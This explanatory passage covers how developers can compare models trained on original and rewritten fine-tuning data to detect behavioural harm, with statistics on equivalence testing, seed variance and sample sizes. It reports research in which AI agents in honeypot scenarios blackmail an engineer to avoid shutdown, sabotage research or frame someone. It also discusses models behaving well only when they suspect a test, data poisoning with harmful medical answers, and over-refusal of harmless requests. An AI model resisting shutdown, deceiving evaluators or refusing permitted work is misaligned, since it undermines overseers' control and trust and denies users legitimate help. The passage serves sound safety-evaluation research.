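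The records should also cover the rewriter's own training data, since a rewriter may have inherited a trait from an earlier model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed traits through repeated rounds in which each student became the next teacher. Traits that reached the first student faded only slowly over later rounds. A developer who checks only the most recent rewriter's prompt could therefore miss a trait that entered several models earlier.

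## Can one compare the models trained on the old and the new data?

A developer can train some copies of a model on the original data and others on the rewritten data, then compare how they behave. This is the most direct test of a model-level property, and it can reveal effects that comparing records may miss, such as subliminal learning and emergent misalignment.

This method is differential testing applied to two trained models instead of two programs. Unlike two correct versions of a program, which should agree exactly, two models trained on identical data will often answer differently. The developer therefore has to compare how often each model shows a given behavior, and needs to know how much that rate varies between training runs on the same data.

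### Setting up the comparison

1. List the behaviors that matter. For each protected one, set a margin, the largest change that would be acceptable. For example, the rate of misconduct in a set of test scenarios may rise by at most one percentage point.
2. Choose tests that nobody used while developing the rewrite.
3. Train several copies of the model on each version of the data, with different random seeds. Keep the starting weights, the other datasets and the training settings the same.
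4. Give every model the same prompts, and grade the answers without knowing which data produced them.
5. Compare the difference, and the uncertainty around it, with the margin.

A developer has to set the margin before seeing the results, because one who has already seen a rise of 1.4 points can easily decide that a margin of 1.5 would have been fine.

The two models must also have had the same earlier stages of training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about desired conduct, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values. Comparing a new model with last year's release would therefore reveal little about the effect of a rewrite, even if the rewrite were the only deliberate change to the fine-tuning data.

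The developer should also check that the test can detect damage. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned small open models on 6,000 medical answers after replacing a chosen share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. One test used 30 questions, each in six wordings, to measure whether a model would decline more resources or access than its task needed. When a quarter of the training answers were harmful, one model's rate of good answers fell by about 5 points, but the test could reliably detect only falls of about 8 points or more. A developer who relied on that test could have approved the harmful dataset.

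An average over many behaviors can also hide damage. In Kaplan's preliminary run, two of seven kinds of behavior clearly changed, but the overall score did not.

### The same data, trained five times

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much results vary with the random seed. They fine-tuned small models five times on the same harmless data with the same settings, then gave each model 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, one copy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 73% of the requests and another with 82%. Some of that gap came from randomness in how the models generated answers, rather than in training. But a developer who saw a nine-point gap between one model trained on the old data and one trained on the new would probably have blamed the rewrite.

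Seeds don't always matter this much. When Kaplan repeated three of the fine-tunes with a second seed, the results agreed within their margins of error. A developer can't know in advance how much the seed will matter. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

Fraser and colleagues also made a comparison close to the one needed by a developer who rewrites training data. They kept the questions in two datasets but replaced the human-written answers with answers from the model they were about to train. Again using five seeds, they found that models trained on their own answers complied with far fewer unsafe requests than those trained on the human-written answers. Neither set of answers was about safety, so reading them would not have suggested this result.

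### "Not significant" doesn't mean "the same"

Developers often report that a difference is not statistically significant and treat the two models as equivalent. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference. With few trials, almost no result would be surprising, so a smaller test makes it easier to conclude, without good evidence, that a rewrite was harmless.

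In an equivalence test, the developer has to show that any difference between the models is small. The usual method is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and conclude that the models are equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin. The results in the table are invented and don't account for variation between seeds, and the margin is one point either way.

| Trials per model | Misconduct, old data | Misconduct, new data | 90% interval for the difference (points) | Conclusion |
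|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 8 (2.0%) | 8 (2.0%) | −1.6 to +1.6 | Undecided |
| 4,000 | 80 (2.0%) | 92 (2.3%) | −0.2 to +0.8 | Within the margin |
| 40,000 | 800 (2.0%) | 920 (2.3%) | +0.1 to +0.5 | Within the margin |

In the first row, the two models did equally badly, but the true rate for the model trained on the new data could be more than a point higher. In the last row, the difference is statistically significant but too small to matter by the developer's standard.

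If the developer would welcome a fall in misconduct, only the upper end of the interval has to stay within the margin. This resembles refinement in compilers, because the new version may be better than the old one but not worse.

### How many trials?

Suppose the original data gives a misconduct rate of 2% and the developer wants to notice if the new data raises it to 3%. The standard formula for the number of trials per model is

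n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With 0.02 and 0.03, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0487 / 0.0001, or about 3,800 trials per model. Kaplan does a similar calculation for rates of 0.4% and 0.9%, which are typical of published work on misaligned open models, and gets about 4,000.

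The trials have to be independent. Asking 38 questions 100 times each produces 3,800 answers, but if one question confuses the new model, 100 of the answers will be wrong for the same reason. In Kaplan's data, using several wordings of each question multiplied the variance by up to three, and a threefold increase would raise the number of trials needed from 3,800 to about 11,400. *evalci* (2026), which describes a program for analyzing such tests, reports that standard errors that account for repeated questions can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for these standard errors and for comparing two models question by question, which removes some of the noise caused by differences in question difficulty.

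Variation between seeds adds to all this, and more trials can't remove it. Suppose the true misconduct rate varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of σ. If the developer trains k models on each version and runs N independent trials per version in total, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × [σ²/k + p(1 − p)/N])

The next table assumes that σ is half a percentage point and p is about 2.5%.

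| Models per version | Trials per model | Standard error of the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,800 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 38,000 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 475 | 0.44 |

With one model per version, running ten times as many trials barely reduces the standard error, but spreading the original 3,800 trials over eight models nearly halves it. Even then, a true difference of one point is about 2.3 standard errors, so the developer would need more models, more trials or both for an 80% chance of detecting it.

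### Transcripts that all passed the judge

Anthropic's work on agentic misalignment shows what comparing trained models can reveal. In 2025 the company reported that models from several developers, acting as autonomous agents in fictional scenarios, sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In May 2026 Kutasov and colleagues described how Anthropic had tried to train this behavior out of Claude.

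The experiments measured misbehavior with honeypots, which are test situations designed to tempt the model to misbehave. In three groups of honeypots, the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, the model used in most of these experiments, misbehaved in 22% of trials on average. Anthropic pretrained it before publishing the scenarios, so its pretraining data could not have included descriptions of them.

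The first attempt trained the model on the right behavior in similar situations. Claude generated tens of thousands of new honeypots, and a judge kept only transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 of them reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Choosing transcripts with a reward model worked even less well.

The team then sampled new responses to such honeypots with an extra system prompt and deleted that prompt before training. The best prompt instructed the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. The judge applied the same filter as before, but training on these transcripts reduced misconduct to about 3%.

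A validator that checked whether the assistant behaved well would have approved both datasets, which differed in the assistant's explanations. In a sample transcript without the extra prompt, the assistant refuses to sabotage a competing system but spends most of its answer on its goals and the competitor's failings. With the prompt, it discusses its ethical obligations and looks for a legitimate way to object. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that showing good reasons for an action works better than showing the action alone.

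The datasets also differed in size because the filter removed more transcripts from some than from others. The team repeated some measurements with 8,000 transcripts per dataset and got similar results.

Other developers prepare data similarly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling responses with a safety policy in the system prompt and removing the policy before training. A second model rewrites the reasoning so that it no longer reads like a recitation of the policy. A validator has to treat the policy's removal as deliberate.

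### The step that made the difference

Kutasov and colleagues wanted training data that looked less like the test. In their "difficult advice" dataset, the user faces the ethical dilemma and Claude only gives advice. One user, for example, is a security architect for a power grid who asks how far automated defenses should be able to act without human approval. The pipeline has six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution into sections.
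2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem with fairly high stakes.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review the prompt and improve it, for instance by making the user sound more like a real person.
5. Generate a response with an added system prompt that encourages following the constitution.
6. Have Claude review the whole transcript beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the response to fit it better.

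They then left out individual steps, trained a model on each resulting dataset and ran the honeypots again.

| Training data | Approximate size (tokens) | Misconduct in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, filtered by a judge | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, sampled with the best system prompt | 30 million | 3% |
| The same method, more data | 85 million | 1% |
| Difficult advice, all six steps | 3 million | 1% |
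| Difficult advice without step 4 | – | 2% |
| Difficult advice without step 6 | – | 19% |

Step 4 made no clear difference. Without step 6, nearly all of the benefit disappeared, even though the responses already came from a model told to follow the constitution. Adding a system prompt had brought the honeypot dataset down to 3%, but it was not enough here. A developer therefore can't assume a transformation that worked on one dataset will work as well on another.

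How much step 6 mattered was clear only from the trained models, and would have been hard to predict by comparing the responses before and after the step. If both versions gave sensible advice, a judge asked whether the rewrite preserved that advice would probably say yes, and a developer might then drop the step to save money.

The large differences are convincing because several datasets with better reasoning gave similar results. The drop from 22% to 15% is less certain, since Kutasov and colleagues don't report results for separate training seeds, and Fraser and colleagues saw a larger gap between seeds in a much smaller model. It is also hard to distinguish 1% from 2% with only three groups of scenarios.

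### Documents, conversations and unused tools

Some of the other experiments changed the form of the training data but kept most of its content. To teach Claude about its constitution, the team generated documents such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. They then made a chat version of each dataset by writing a user question for each document and using a lightly rephrased copy of the document as the answer.

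Reformatting the data kept nearly every sentence but changed what the models learned. Models trained on the documents recalled facts about the constitution better and made up fewer than models trained on the chat version, though the two were closer on open-ended questions about values. Kutasov and colleagues suggest, but have not confirmed, that models are used to learning facts from documents, and that the chat version may also teach them that the assistant invents information when asked about this subject.

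In another experiment, they left the user's request unchanged in a set of reinforcement-learning tasks but wrote more varied system prompts and added descriptions of tools that were never useful for the task. Models trained on a mixture that included these tasks still improved faster on the honeypots, by a small but statistically significant amount.

Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail. With smaller models, the team found that the benefit of the documents survived later reinforcement learning. Testing this matters when a developer compares models halfway through training to save money, because a later stage could erase a difference between the models or create one.

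### When the training data resembles the test

Training on honeypots improved the honeypot results but did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on such data and almost stopped blackmailing people in the test, but in situations far from that data it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not train on it. Among the experimental models, the one trained on difficult advice did best in the audits, although its dataset was about a tenth the size of the smaller honeypot set.

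The same problem can spoil a comparison between models trained on the old and new data. If a developer adjusts the rewriter until the new model does well on a test, the score partly measures that adjustment and may not reveal damage elsewhere. The developer should leave at least one set of tests unused until the rewrite is finished.

Held-out tests cover only a finite set of situations, even when the results are good. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. A developer should therefore not assume that an improvement, or the absence of harm, will extend to untested situations, even though the difficult-advice result shows that some training does generalize.

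### Watching for changes in refusals

Refusals need a separate comparison because even harmless training data can weaken them. Wang and colleagues, who reworded mathematics solutions to reduce forgetting, recommend running safety tests before and after fine-tuning to detect changes in what the model refuses. They also recommend having people try to provoke bad behavior from the trained model.

A before-and-after test can detect drift, but it can't show whether the rewrite caused it. In Kaplan's experiments, training on correct medical advice made Llama 3.1 8B refuse 19 percentage points fewer harmful requests. The developer also needs a model trained on the original data, as in this invented example:

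| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 90% | 5% |
| Trained on the original data | 71% | 4% |
| Trained on the rewritten data | 84% | 19% |

Training on the original data weakened refusals of harmful requests more than training on the rewritten data did, so someone who compared only the first and last rows would wrongly conclude that the rewrite had weakened them. The rewrite's actual drawback is that the model now refuses nearly one harmless request in five.

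*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports an example of this trade-off in an experiment with OLMo2-7B. Rewriting influential training responses to favor refusal made the model refuse harmful requests more often, but the model also did noticeably worse on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that can sound dangerous. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests should therefore have separate margins.

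### A change that reasoning hides

Kaplan found that comparing models in only one setting can miss a large change. Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before it answers, or answer directly. The table shows how far, in percentage points, the rate of good answers on the self-interest test fell below that of a model trained only on correct medical advice.

| Share of harmful answers in training | Fall with reasoning on | Fall with reasoning off |
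|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers was equivalent to the one trained on correct advice within a margin of three points. With reasoning off, the same weights gave far worse answers. The equivalence result was valid for the setting tested, but it would not hold for an operator who turned reasoning off to save money.

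The training answers contained no written reasoning, so the training may have mainly changed how the model answers directly. It is not known whether the same gap appears in larger models or in models trained on data with reasoning. Testing the models both with and without written reasoning would at least double the number of answers to collect, but it would need no extra training.

### If the model suspects a test

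Comparing two models cancels some errors. If a judge is equally lenient toward both, its leniency will often have little effect on the difference between their scores. It is harder to correct for models that suspect they are being tested. If both behave well whenever they do, their scores may match even though one would behave worse with real users. If rewriting the data made the new model better at recognizing tests, its score could improve while its ordinary behavior stayed the same.

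Kaplan's judges gave the test questions an average of 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test. The self-interest questions that looked most like tests showed at least as much change as the others, which is mildly reassuring. But all the questions were fairly test-like, so this doesn't show how the models would behave with real users. Lindsey reports growing concern at Anthropic that developers will catch fewer problems by reading what models write, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it out.

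### Small models and large bills

These comparisons take little computing for small models. Wang and colleagues used the equivalent of about 5.8 hours on one high-end processor to fine-tune a 3-billion-parameter model. At that rate, training twenty models, ten on each version of the data, would take about 116 hours, or just under five days, on one such processor. Repeating the full training of a leading model twenty times for every rewrite would take far too much computing, so developers test small models and hope that the results carry over.

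Results from small models sometimes hold for larger ones. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten kinds of misconduct, and the best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the gap in size between a test model and a leading model can be much wider. Wang and colleagues tested no models above 7 billion parameters, and Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence of how their methods scale.

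A small model can also lack the ability that makes a rewrite dangerous. If it can't carry out a long plan, testing it won't show that the new data encourages deceptive plans. Harm in a small model is a good reason to stop and investigate a rewrite. If the small models show no harm, the developer should still train at least one pair of larger models before using the rewritten data to train a model that can act on its own.
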